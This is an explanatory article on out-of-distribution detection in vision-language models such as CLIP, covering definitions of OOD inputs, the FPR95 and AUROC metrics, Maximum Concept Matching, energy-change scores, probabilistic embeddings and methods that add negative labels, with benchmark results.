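# Out-of-distribution detection in vision-language models

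## What counts as an out-of-distribution input for a vision-language model?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that fall outside the classes or data that a machine-learning model's users treat as known. Inputs that fall inside are in-distribution (ID). Detection matters for vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, because they usually return an answer even when none fits.

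Suppose an app names the breed of a dog in a photograph by choosing from a fixed list. If someone uploads a picture of a wolf, no name on the list is right, but the model still ranks them all and the app shows the top one, most likely husky or malamute. To prevent this, an out-of-distribution detector first computes a score from the image and compares it with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the image goes to the classifier. Otherwise, the app replies that it cannot name the breed. The detector should reject the wolf but accept a husky photographed at dusk, because husky is on the list.

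Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, posed the problem in this form for neural networks. They distinguished it from the related problem of predicting whether a classifier will get an ordinary test image wrong. Later work has often conflated the two, and vision-language models have made the term "out-of-distribution" even more ambiguous because of how they arrive at an answer.

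### How CLIP compares an image with a list of names

Most research on the subject uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built it from two neural networks, one that encodes images and one that encodes text. Both end in a projection into the same space, so a photograph and a sentence each become a vector of the same length. The usual measure of how well two such vectors match is cosine similarity, the dot product after scaling both to length 1:

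cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

CLIP is trained contrastively on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N = 32,768 pairs and computes all N × N similarities between its images and texts. The training objective increases the N similarities that belong to true pairs and decreases the other N² − N. CLIP therefore learns which text goes with which image rather than a fixed set of classes.

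To classify an image, the user writes each class name into a prompt such as "a photo of a [class]", and the text encoder turns each prompt into a vector. The model picks the class whose vector is most similar to the image's vector, with no training for the new task. The prompt is used because a class name alone can be ambiguous ("boxer" is both a dog breed and an athlete) and because internet captions are seldom a single word. Radford and colleagues found that this template alone raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by 1.3%.

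A softmax turns the similarities s₁, …, s_K for K classes into probabilities:

p_k = exp(s_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

The temperature, τ, magnifies the differences between the similarities when it is small and shrinks them when it is large. CLIP learns τ during training, with a minimum of 0.01. Entropy, H = −Σ p_k log p_k, measures how widely the probability is spread across the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally probable. The following invented numbers illustrate both temperature and entropy for a list of three breeds.

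| Photograph | Similarity to husky, beagle, poodle | Softmax at τ = 1 | Softmax at τ = 0.01 | Entropy at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0.30, 0.24, 0.22 | 34.9%, 32.9%, 32.2% | 99.7%, 0.2%, below 0.1% | 0.02 |
| Wolf | 0.26, 0.25, 0.24 | 33.7%, 33.3%, 33.0% | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 0.83 |

The probabilities also add up to 100% for the wolf, since a softmax has no option for "none of these". The wolf can still be detected because its highest similarity is lower and its probabilities are flatter than for an in-distribution image. Most detectors for CLIP use some version of that difference, beginning with Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), which takes the highest softmax value as its score.

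### Patch tokens, class tokens and visual tokens

CLIP's image encoder comes in several versions, and OOD research mostly uses the vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design. A vision transformer cuts an image of H × W pixels into HW/P² square patches of P × P pixels. For example, a 224 × 224 image cut into 16 × 16 patches yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A trained linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, called the patch token, and a second vector added to it encodes the patch's position in the image.

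The model then adds one extra vector, the class token (often written [CLS]), to the front of the sequence. It starts out the same for every image. In each layer, self-attention mixes information among all 197 vectors, so by the last layer the class token contains information from the whole image, and its final state represents the image. CLIP projects this state into the shared space and compares it with the prompts. This vector is the global feature. Standard classification does not use the 196 patch tokens at this step, although each also carries information, partly about its own patch and partly about the rest of the image.

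Text-generating vision-language models, which papers call LVLMs or MLLMs, do use the image encoder's patch tokens. In a common design, a small trained network converts them into visual tokens, which are vectors of the same width as the language model's word vectors. Some designs merge neighbouring patches first to shorten the sequence. The language model receives the visual tokens along with the user's question and generates its answer one word fragment at a time. At each step a softmax runs over the whole vocabulary of fragments, so entropy can be computed here too, but it measures uncertainty about the next fragment rather than about which class the image belongs to.

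### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

In most work on CLIP, an input is OOD when it belongs to none of the classes that the user has listed. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, define ID classes by the task at hand and explicitly not by the data CLIP learned from. The first survey of the field, by Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, treats this as a break with the past. Older definitions referred to the training distribution, or to inputs on which a model cannot generalise, and neither fits a model with training data as broad as CLIP's. A second survey, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, writes the condition as two label sets with no member in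 common. (The surveys differ mainly in how they sort the methods: Miyai and colleagues by whether a method uses ID images, Li, Zhang and colleagues by what it uses of OOD images and OOD text.)

Under this definition, the wolf is OOD for the breed app. If someone adds "wolf" to the list, it is no longer OOD, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

In the older sense, an OOD input is one unlike the training data. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on uncertainty in neural networks, uses the term this way when it treats pictures of house numbers as OOD for a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. In this sense, the wolf is almost certainly not OOD for CLIP. Radford and colleagues collected CLIP's training pairs with 500,000 search queries, which included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and "wolf" occurs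 far more often than that.

Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training images for anything resembling MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and found almost nothing. CLIP reached only 88% accuracy on MNIST, less than a simple logistic regression on the raw pixels. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *OODBench* that for most mainstream models, developers keep the training data closed even when they publish the weights, so outsiders cannot directly establish what lies outside it.

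Another meaning is based on the model's errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it gets right, D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω(x) is the true answer. Everything else is "out-of-model-scope". They argue that a safety monitor exists to catch errors and that researchers should grade it on errors. Images outside the class list still count as out of scope, because a cat-or-dog classifier cannot be right about a frog. But images of listed classes are also out of scope if the model misclassifies them, as when it labels a cat as a dog.

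They illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 classifier and increasingly bright copies of its test images. Accuracy falls from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. If the first brightened set counts as OOD, a perfect OOD detector rejects about four correct answers for every wrong one. If the originals count as ID, the same detector accepts the 6.3% of them that the classifier gets wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on camera-based aircraft landing, takes the same position and regards OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for model errors.

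The three meanings of "out-of-distribution" lead to different decisions on MNIST when CLIP's class list is the ten digits. A detector of inputs outside the class list should accept every image, because each one shows a listed digit. A detector of unfamiliar data should reject nearly all of them, because hardly any resemble CLIP's training data. A detector of errors should reject only the 12% that CLIP misclassifies.

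Scope also differs between models. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 vision-language models on images of 560 unusual concepts, from recent inventions to objects with misleading text on them. They counted a concept as recognised when its similarity to the image exceeded a threshold, set for each model so that about 95% of unrelated background images would stay below it for every concept on the list. Recognition ranged from 1.3% to 79.8% across the models. On a harder subset, the rates for OpenAI's own CLIP variants spanned 23 percentage points, so whether a concept is "known to CLIP" depends on the variant. These rates differ from accuracy because an image can fall below the threshold and still match the right name better than any other name on a list.

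The class-list definition has no obvious counterpart for text-generating models, since the user supplies a question and often no list of classes. Miyai and colleagues describe one replacement, unsolvable problem detection, in which the model should decline to answer when the right option is missing, when the options are unrelated to the question, or when the question does not fit the image. Lin and colleagues instead count an object as OOD if it is marginal to its scene or has an unusual form, even when its category is common. Results on one of these tasks do not carry over to the other, or to CLIP with a class list.

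### Kinds of shift and kinds of uncertainty

A further distinction, between semantic and covariate shift, applies across these meanings. In a semantic shift, the test inputs have labels that do not occur in training. In a covariate shift, known things look different, so the distribution of images P(x) changes while the relation of label to image, P(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an airplane shown to a cat-or-dog classifier as an example of semantic shift, and noise, or cartoons in place of photographs, as examples of covariate shift.

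When a class list defines what is in-distribution (ID), only a semantic shift makes an image OOD, so a detector should accept a cartoon husky as a husky. Miyai and colleagues describe a stricter form of the task, full-spectrum OOD detection, which tests this by adding corrupted and restyled images to the ID side. However, Guérin and colleagues list several detectors designed to catch rain, noise or changes in brightness. Factory inspection also requires detecting differences within a class, since a scratched part belongs to the same class as a sound one. The labels are inconsistent too. Lin and colleagues call their unusual objects "semantic OOD" but elsewhere describe their benchmark as a test of covariate shift, which is also how Luo and colleagues classify it.

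The other distinction is between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and the right training data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. If a photograph is so blurred that a husky and a malamute look alike, it stays ambiguous no matter how many dogs are in the training set. An OOD detector should respond to epistemic uncertainty and ignore aleatoric uncertainty, but the entropy of a single softmax does not distinguish them, because an even split between two breeds can result from a blurred photograph of a dog or from an animal that fits neither breed.

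Li, Lu and colleagues make a closely related distinction between label uncertainty (which known class an image belongs to) and OOD uncertainty (whether it belongs to any of them). Detectors that use label uncertainty to estimate OOD uncertainty reject ambiguous ID images and accept OOD images that share a strong feature with some class. Measuring distances between features does not solve this problem. In one of their experiments, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, and a distance-based score distinguished dogs from the trained classes barely better than chance. They argue that estimating epistemic uncertainty explicitly, for instance by comparing several networks, does not solve it either, because training a classifier only to separate cars from trucks does not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog.

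That argument concerns classifiers trained only on the ID classes, and it applies only partly to CLIP. CLIP's training text covers wolves as well as dogs, so its features may well separate the two, but it is unclear whether a given score uses those features.

### FPR95 and AUROC

Most papers report the same two metrics. Both treat ID as the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD image that the detector accepts as ID.

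FPR95 is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted as ID when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. If a test has 20 ID images and 10 OOD images, the threshold is set so that 19 of the ID images score above it. If 4 of the OOD images also score above it, FPR95 is 40%. Setting this threshold requires a sample of ID images, even for a detector that needs no training images to compute its score.

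AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image. The same test has 20 × 10 = 200 such pairs, so if the ID image scores higher in 180 of them, AUROC is 90%. Random scoring gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can do well even if its scores make no sense as probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which assigned the noise an average confidence of 91%. Using that confidence to distinguish noise from digits still gave an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually scored even higher.

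Neither FPR95 nor AUROC depends on how common OOD images are, although that frequency matters a great deal in practice. Given 1,000 images of which 10 are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 40% catches 6 of the OOD images but also rejects about 50 ordinary ones, so roughly nine alarms in ten are false. For such imbalanced cases, Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which accounts for the proportions, but papers on CLIP mostly give FPR95 and AUROC.

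### The standard test

The usual benchmark takes ImageNet-1k, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, as ID and draws OOD images from subsets of four other collections. The subsets come from *MOS* (2021), a paper on OOD detection with many classes that predates the use of CLIP for this task. *MOS* used hand-picked categories that do not occur in ImageNet-1k.

| OOD set | What it contains | Selection | Images |
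|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | Plant species | 110 classes | 10,000 |
| SUN | Scenes in nature, such as forests and icebergs | 50 classes | 10,000 |
| Places | Scenes | 50 classes | 10,000 |
| Textures | Surface patterns | The whole collection | 5,640 |

Papers report FPR95 and AUROC for each of the four sets, along with their averages. Before CLIP, using the highest softmax probability of a conventional image classifier gave an average FPR95 of 77.0% and an average AUROC of 79.3%. *MOS* improved these to 40.0% and 90.1% with a method that sorts the classes into groups and trains an "others" category for each group. The method's FPR95 was 9.3% on iNaturalist but 60.4% on Textures.

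The four sets are fairly far from ImageNet's classes in meaning, and researchers have since added closer ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues list several as "near-OOD". Ming and colleagues split ImageNet itself so that dogs are ID and wolves are OOD, which is a small version of the breed app's problem. Nearly all of these tests still use the class-list definition, partly because it is the easiest to apply. Researchers can determine which images are OOD by comparing two lists of labels. Forests and icebergs count as OOD no matter how many photographs of them CLIP was trained on. An ImageNet photograph that the model misclassifies counts as ID, so a detector scores worse for rejecting it, even though rejecting it prevents a wrong answer.

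## How can one embedding of the whole image reveal an unfamiliar input?

The global feature of an unfamiliar image should match none of the class names well. In 2022, Ming and colleagues turned this idea into a score called Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), which later papers still use as a baseline.

### Maximum Concept Matching step by step

MCM starts like ordinary CLIP classification. It embeds the K class prompts, which is necessary only once per list, takes the cosine similarity s_i between each of them and the image's global feature, and applies a softmax with temperature τ. The score is the highest of the resulting probabilities:

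S_MCM = max_i exp(s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

The detector then compares the score with a threshold λ. If the score is at least λ, the image counts as ID and receives the name with the highest similarity. Otherwise it counts as OOD.

The following invented example has three classes. The third image belongs to one of them, but two of the class names fit it equally well, as with a blurred dog that could be a husky or a malamute.

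| Image | Cosine similarities | MCM at τ = 1 | MCM at τ = 0.1 | MCM at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.30, 0.22, 0.20 | 0.354 | 0.550 | 0.9996 |
| Unknown | 0.23, 0.22, 0.21 | 0.337 | 0.367 | 0.665 |
| Known but ambiguous | 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.344 | 0.422 | 0.500 |

With three classes, the score cannot fall below 1/3. At τ = 1, all three images score close to that minimum, but a threshold of 0.34 still separates the unknown image from the other two. At CLIP's minimum of τ = 0.01, the scores look more decisive, but no threshold separates them correctly because the unknown image scores higher than the ambiguous known one. A very low temperature makes the score depend on how much more closely the best name matches the image than the second best does, which reflects label uncertainty rather than OOD uncertainty.

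Ming and colleagues therefore use τ = 1, and they found similar performance anywhere between 0.5 and 100. A first-order expansion of the formula explains why the exact value matters so little. When τ is large compared with the differences between the similarities,

S_MCM ≈ (1/K) × [1 + (s_max − s_mean) / τ]

where s_max is the highest similarity and s_mean the average of all K. MCM then ranks images by the lead of the best name over the average name, and a higher temperature shrinks every lead by the same factor. The leads in the table are 0.06, 0.01 and 0.033.

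### Why softmax helps CLIP and hurts ordinary classifiers

A detector could skip the softmax and use the highest cosine similarity as its score. With ImageNet-1k as the class list, this raises MCM's average FPR95 from 42.7% to 69.1%.

CLIP's similarities mostly fall between 0.1 and 0.3, even between an image and its correct name, and the highest similarities of known and unknown images overlap heavily. Softmax depends only on the differences between similarities, so adding 0.05 to every similarity leaves the probabilities unchanged. An image that lies close to all the text vectors therefore doesn't get a higher probability for that reason.

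An ordinary classifier is different because its training loss (cross-entropy) already pushes the output for the correct class far above the rest. Softmax exaggerates these large differences, so unknown images also get confident predictions. Ming and colleagues show this with a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features with ImageNet labels. Using the highest softmax probability as the score gave an average FPR95 of 59.9%. The energy score, which uses log Σ exp(output) and so keeps the overall level of the outputs, gave 35.9%.

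### The theorem and its limits

Ming and colleagues also offer a proof that softmax helps. It rests on the observation that an OOD image is about equally similar to all the class names. Formally, let s₍₂₎ be the second-highest similarity of an OOD image. The assumption is that some small number δ satisfies, for practically every OOD image,

(1 / (K − 1)) × Σ (s₍₂₎ − s_i) < δ

where the sum runs over all classes except the best match. In words, once the best match is set aside, the remaining similarities lie on average within δ of the runner-up.

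Let λ be the threshold for MCM and λ_raw the threshold for the highest cosine similarity without softmax. The theorem then states that MCM accepts no more OOD images than the raw similarity does, provided that

τ > T = λ (K − 1) (λ_raw + δ − s₍₂₎) / (Kλ − 1)

As a check, they took 100 ImageNet classes as ID and iNaturalist's plants as OOD. From plots of the scores, they estimated λ_raw ≈ 0.26, δ ≈ 0.03, s₍₂₎ ≈ 0.23 and λ ≈ 0.011, which gives T ≈ 0.65. They used a temperature of 1, which is above this value, and softmax did reduce FPR95, by 22.6 percentage points.

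However, the numerical check is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. A threshold of 0.0106 also rounds to 0.011, but it gives T ≈ 1.05, so the guarantee no longer covers τ = 1. The value of s₍₂₎ also varies between images, so a guarantee for all OOD images has to use the least favourable value. If an OOD image resembles several listed classes, as a wolf does when the list contains many dog breeds, its s₍₂₎ is far above the average score across the names, and δ must be larger. With the other estimates unchanged, T passes 1 once δ exceeds about 0.06.

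MCM can also fail on an OOD image that resembles exactly one listed class. Suppose a wolf has similarities of 0.29, 0.22 and 0.20 to husky, beagle and poodle. The wolf is clearly closest to husky, which violates the informal version of the assumption, but the formal version still holds because it leaves out the best match. The wolf's MCM score at τ = 1 is 0.351, almost the same as the 0.354 of the known image above, so a threshold that accepts most huskies will probably accept the wolf too. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it only compares two detectors, and both can accept the same wolf.

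For some class lists, softmax makes detection worse. On Oxford-Pet, which contains cat and dog breeds, the raw similarity had an FPR95 of 0.1%, compared with 1.7% for MCM, so the theorem's conditions cannot have held there. This is probably because a photograph of a cat is fairly similar to every cat breed, which reduces the right breed's margin over the others, while a forest is dissimilar to all of them. The overall level of similarity would then distinguish the cat from the forest, but softmax removes that information.

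### How MCM performed in 2022

Ming and colleagues tested MCM with eight class lists, using the four standard OOD sets each time. The results below are averages over the four sets for CLIP-B/16, a mid-sized version of CLIP.

| Class list | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet-10 | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Oxford-Pet (cat and dog breeds) | 1.7% | 99.6% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 1.9% | 99.4% |
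| ImageNet-20 | 2.6% | 99.3% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 7.1% | 98.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | 32.6% | 94.5% |
| ImageNet-1k | 42.7% | 90.8% |

Among the ImageNet lists, performance falls steeply as the list grows, because a longer list is more likely to contain a name that fits an OOD image by accident. The variety of the classes also matters, since 200 bird species gave far better results than 100 ImageNet classes. The birds are all alike and a forest resembles none of them, whereas the 100 classes are a random sample of ImageNet and cover much more of the visual world. The near-perfect results at the top of the table come from easy distinctions, such as telling a car from a plant, so they are little evidence of how well the method handles harder cases.

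On ImageNet-1k, MCM's FPR95 also varied with the OOD set, from 30.9% on iNaturalist to 57.8% on Textures. Using the larger CLIP-L/14 lowered the average to 38.2%, and averaging the text vectors of five different prompts lowered it to 35.2%. Both results beat the 40.0% of *MOS*, which needs training, while MCM does not. Labelled images still helped when used with a suitable score. The linear classifier with the energy score had an FPR95 of 29.4% on CLIP-L/14, about nine points lower than MCM with a single prompt.

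Ming and colleagues tested whether the text contributes anything by comparing MCM with the Mahalanobis score, which uses only image features. This score represents each class by the average feature of its training images and measures how far a test image lies from the nearest average, taking into account how much the features vary in each direction. Both methods used the same CLIP image encoder. The hard test was ImageNet-10 against ImageNet-20, which puts dogs in one set and wolves in the other.

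| ID and OOD | MCM | Mahalanobis | Softmax of the linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 | 5.0% | 78.3% | 9.4% |
| ImageNet-20 and ImageNet-10 | 12.9% | 43.0% | 12.5% |
| Waterbirds and empty backgrounds | 5.9% | 2.2% | 39.6% |

*FPR95; lower is better.*

MCM beat Mahalanobis by a wide margin on the similar classes, and also on ImageNet-1k, where its AUROC was 90.8% against 73.1%. The linear classifier, which also uses only image features, roughly matched MCM on the similar classes, so this gap does not show that image features alone are too weak. Mahalanobis did worse partly because it has to estimate a large covariance matrix, which is unreliable with few images per class.

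In the Waterbirds test, the ID images show birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the OOD images show the same kinds of background without a bird. Mahalanobis did best. The linear classifier did badly, probably because its training images linked each type of bird to a background and it learned to rely on that link. MCM had no such training and avoided this problem.

### Scoring the change in energy

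*△Energy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the energy of all the similarities, E₀ = −log Σ exp(s_j / τ). It then sets the highest similarity to zero, computes the energy again as E₁, and uses the difference E₁ − E₀ as the score. The difference is large when one name fits the image much better than the others, and small when all the names fit about equally badly.

At τ = 0.1, the energy change is 0.740 for the known image in the first table and 0.401 for the unknown one. Their MCM scores were 0.550 and 0.367, so the gap between the two images has widened from 0.18 to 0.34. In practice, Zhu and colleagues use τ = 0.01. They also restore the highest similarity, repeat the calculation for the second-highest, and average the two changes. Their test run took 18 seconds, only one second longer than MCM.

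They prove two theorems about the score, but neither explains why it should detect better. The first shows that the energy change separates a known from an unknown image by a wider gap than MCM does, assuming that the known image has the higher maximum similarity and that the other similarities contribute about equally for both images. A wider gap alone does not improve AUROC or FPR95, which depend only on the order of the scores. When only the highest similarity is removed and τ = 0.01, the energy change is almost exactly −log(1 − p), where p is the highest softmax probability at that temperature, so it ranks images in the same order as MCM with τ = 0.01. Any improvement over that has to come from the second similarity.

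The other theorem states that the energy change has a false positive rate no higher than MCM's if the highest similarity is at most τ × ln 2. At τ = 0.01 that limit is 0.007, far below CLIP's usual similarities of 0.1 to 0.3, so the theorem does not apply to the experiments. It also assumes the same threshold for both scores, whereas in practice each score has its own threshold, set using ID images.

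The experiments, which are more informative, compare the new score with MCM, the original energy score, and MaxLogit, an older score that takes the highest output without a softmax.

| ID and OOD classes | MCM | Energy | MaxLogit | Energy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random 40% of ImageNet-1k and the other 60% | 53.3% | 76.7% | 69.1% | 46.4% |
| All dogs and non-animals | 9.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
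| 30 hunting dogs and 55 other four-legged animals | 56.4% | 8.4% | 8.7% | 5.2% |
| Two mixtures of common classes | 33.1% | 35.0% | 34.3% | 30.1% |
| First 100 ImageNet classes and the other 900 | 4.7% | 2.8% | 2.7% | 2.8% |

*FPR95; lower is better.*

MCM does worst on the hunting dogs. The two older scores without a softmax handled the same animals well, so resemblance between the animals doesn't by itself explain the failure. The cause is probably the one suggested for Oxford-Pet. A hunting dog is similar to all 30 names, so the right one has only a small lead, while the other animals differ from the dogs mainly in their overall similarity to the names. In the first row, the scores without a softmax do much worse than MCM. The list of names there is broad, so nearly every photograph resembles something on it, and overall similarity carries less information.

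The energy change had the lowest or nearly the lowest FPR95 in every row, which makes it a safer choice than MCM when the kind of class list varies. Its advantage over MCM was smaller in other tests. On collections of photographs, cartoons and other styles, its average FPR95 was 25.9%, compared with 27.2% for MCM. When sketches, artworks and other altered versions of ImageNet's classes counted as ID, its FPR95 was 67.2% and MCM's was 70.3%, but ODIN, an older method, did better than both at 61.3%. On the standard ImageNet-1k benchmark, Zhu and colleagues tested the energy change only in combination with a method that adds words for things outside the class list, so its own contribution is hard to judge.

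They also use the idea to train the prompt vectors on 16 images per class, leaving both encoders fixed. An extra loss term keeps the energy stable when part of the image feature is masked. This raised AUROC from 78.7% to 81.9% on the test with altered images, but FPR95 fell only slightly, to 65.9%.

### Embeddings with a spread

All of these scores represent the global feature as an exact point. Other methods replace the point with a probability distribution, whose spread measures how uncertain the embedding is. The two methods described here were built and tested for purposes other than OOD detection, though a wide spread seems a natural warning of an OOD input.

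*ProbVLM* (Upadhyay, Karthik and colleagues, 2023) leaves CLIP unchanged and trains a small network on top of each encoder. For every embedding, the network predicts a bell-like curve with a mean close to the original vector, a scale α and a shape β. A β of 2 gives a Gaussian, and smaller values give heavier tails. The training rewards distributions that cover both the original embedding and the embedding of the matching caption or image. If many different captions could fit an image, its distribution has to be wide.

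The method estimates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, then adds them to get the total uncertainty. It calculates the aleatoric part from the predicted curve as α² Γ(3/β) / Γ(1/β), where Γ is the gamma function. To estimate the epistemic part, it runs the same embedding through the network several times with some units randomly switched off (a technique called dropout) and takes the variance of the predicted means.

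Upadhyay and colleagues tested whether this uncertainty predicts errors in retrieval, where the model has to find the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. They grouped the queries by uncertainty and measured how steadily success declined as uncertainty increased, with 1 meaning a perfectly regular decline. With CLIP and training on COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, the score for finding captions was 0.93 on COCO but only 0.40 to 0.56 on three other collections. For finding images, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.99. Uncertainty also rose as they masked more of an image, which is a sensible response to missing information, but a partly masked photograph of a husky still shows a husky and is not OOD.

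One of their illustrations comes closer to OOD detection. They used the distribution of a single bird photograph to calculate the likelihood of other images from the same bird collection and from COCO. The COCO images generally had lower likelihoods, but some fell in the same range as the bird collection, and several of those showed birds. Plain distances between CLIP's original embeddings separated the two collections more cleanly. The overlap may well reflect meaning better, but the illustration gives no evidence that the distributions improve detection.

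In *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models*, Baumann, Li and colleagues (2024) obtain a distribution without training another network. They use a Laplace approximation to describe how much the weights of each encoder's last linear map, which projects its output into the shared space, could change without making CLIP fit its training data noticeably worse. The result is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, narrow where the training loss rises steeply and wide where it is nearly flat. They estimated it from about 327,000 image–text pairs.

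Uncertain weights make the embedding uncertain too. If φ is the encoder's output before the last map, the variance of the image embedding is proportional to φᵀ A⁻¹ φ, where the matrix A summarises the outputs for the training images. The variance is therefore large when φ points in a direction that was rare in training. A wide spread in turn lowers the expected cosine similarity:

E[cos] ≈ Σ μ_v μ_t / ( √Σ(μ_v² + σ_v²) × √Σ(μ_t² + σ_t²) )

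Here μ and σ² are the means and variances of the image embedding v and the text embedding t, and the sums run over their coordinates. If the image variances add up to 21% of the squared length of the mean vector and the text variances are zero, a similarity of 0.30 drops to about 0.27. The similarities to all the other names shrink by the same factor, and so does the best name's lead over them. In principle, this would lower the MCM score of an unfamiliar image.

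Baumann and colleagues did not test OOD detection, which they name only as a possible application. Their main result is better calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matches its accuracy more closely. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average mismatch fell from 6.3% to 1.9% with practically the same accuracy, and the method added less than 5% to the running time. On sketches of ImageNet's classes, the mismatch fell from 16% to 8%. But all the test images belonged to listed classes, so these results do not show how the model treats images that belong to none. In a single example, covering a clip-art image with more and more grey squares mostly lowered the expected similarity and raised its variance.

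So neither method has been shown to detect OOD inputs by the spread of its embeddings, and the second may well give mixed results. The variance of its image embedding measures how unusual an image is compared with CLIP's training data, and the class list does not affect it. The wolf in the breed app would therefore probably get a narrow distribution, and a handwritten digit might get a wide one even when the class list is the ten digits. The encoder could also lose what is unusual about an image before the last map, because the method assigns no uncertainty to the earlier steps.

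## Does naming things outside the class list improve detection?

Naming things outside the class list greatly improves detection on the standard benchmark. Adding 10,000 words for such things lowers CLIP's average FPR95 from about 44% to 25%, and methods that also learn from the test images bring it below 13%. The added words help less, and sometimes hurt, when the unfamiliar object closely resembles a known class or when none of the words fits it.

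### Scoring the share that goes to known names

MCM compares an image only with the names on the class list. The methods in this section add a second list, here called outside words, and measure how much of the total similarity goes to the known names. With K known names, L outside words and cosine similarities s_i, the usual score is

S = Σ_{i=1…K} exp(s_i / τ) / Σ_{i=1…K+L} exp(s_i / τ)

The score lies between 0 and 1, and a low score means the input is OOD. The made-up example below uses the breed app again, with τ = 0.01 and two added words from outside the class list, "wolf" and "teapot".

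| Photograph | Similarity to husky, beagle, poodle | Similarity to wolf, teapot | Score with both outside words | Score with "teapot" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0.30, 0.24, 0.22 | 0.26, 0.15 | 98.2% | above 99.9% |
| Blurred dog | 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.15 | 99.1% | above 99.9% |
| Wolf | 0.26, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.30, 0.14 | 2.7% | above 99.9% |

The blurred dog passes easily because the formula sums over all the known names, so it doesn't matter that two breeds fit equally well. MCM at the same temperature gave those similarities a score of only 0.5. The last column shows the approach's weakness. Without the word "wolf", the wolf scores as a near-certain dog, because the score measures only whether the known names fit better than the alternatives provided.

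### Mining a large vocabulary

NegLabel, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes words outside the class list from WordNet, a lexical database of English. It embeds the candidates with CLIP's text encoder and keeps those least similar to the known class names, typically 10,000. It needs no images or training.

*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists an average FPR95 of 25.4% and AUROC of 94.2% for NegLabel on the standard test, compared with 43.9% and 90.8% for MCM. The improvement is very uneven. NegLabel's FPR95 is 1.9% on iNaturalist's plants but 43.6% on Textures, probably because WordNet has thousands of plant names and far fewer nouns for surface patterns.

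NegLabel chooses its words by comparing text with text, whereas CLIP learned to compare images with text. A word can therefore be far from every class name and still be close to a photograph of a known class. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows an ImageNet picture of a triceratops for which "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, scored higher than "triceratops". In other cases the right name scores higher than any single outside word, but thousands of weak matches together outweigh it.

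InterNeg averages the features of 16 training images per class and keeps a word only if it is further from every class average than that class's own name is. This lowered FPR95 from 25.4% to 24.1%, a small gain for a method that now needs labelled images. Enlarging the vocabulary has helped more. CSP, another method from 2024, extends NegLabel's pool of words and reaches an FPR95 of 17.5% and an AUROC of 95.8%.

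### Training a text encoder for "no"

CLIPN (2023) trains a second text encoder, along with learnable "no" prompts, to represent the absence of a class, so it doesn't need names for things outside the class list. The alternative to "husky" is then something like "no husky", which in principle covers both wolves and teapots.

CLIPN requires extra training on a large auxiliary dataset, and it does worse than NegLabel on the standard test, with an FPR95 of 31.1% and an AUROC of 93.1%. Nearly all of that difference comes from iNaturalist, where CLIPN's FPR95 is 23.9%. On Places and Textures, CLIPN does two to three points better than NegLabel, which fits the suspicion that WordNet's plant names account for much of NegLabel's good average.

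### Asking a language model for likely confusions

A language model can propose names outside a class list that are tailored to that list. EOE (2024) does this using only the class names. On the standard test, its FPR95 is 30.1% and its AUROC is 93.0%, but on Textures it accepts 57.5% of the OOD images as in-distribution, only slightly fewer than MCM.

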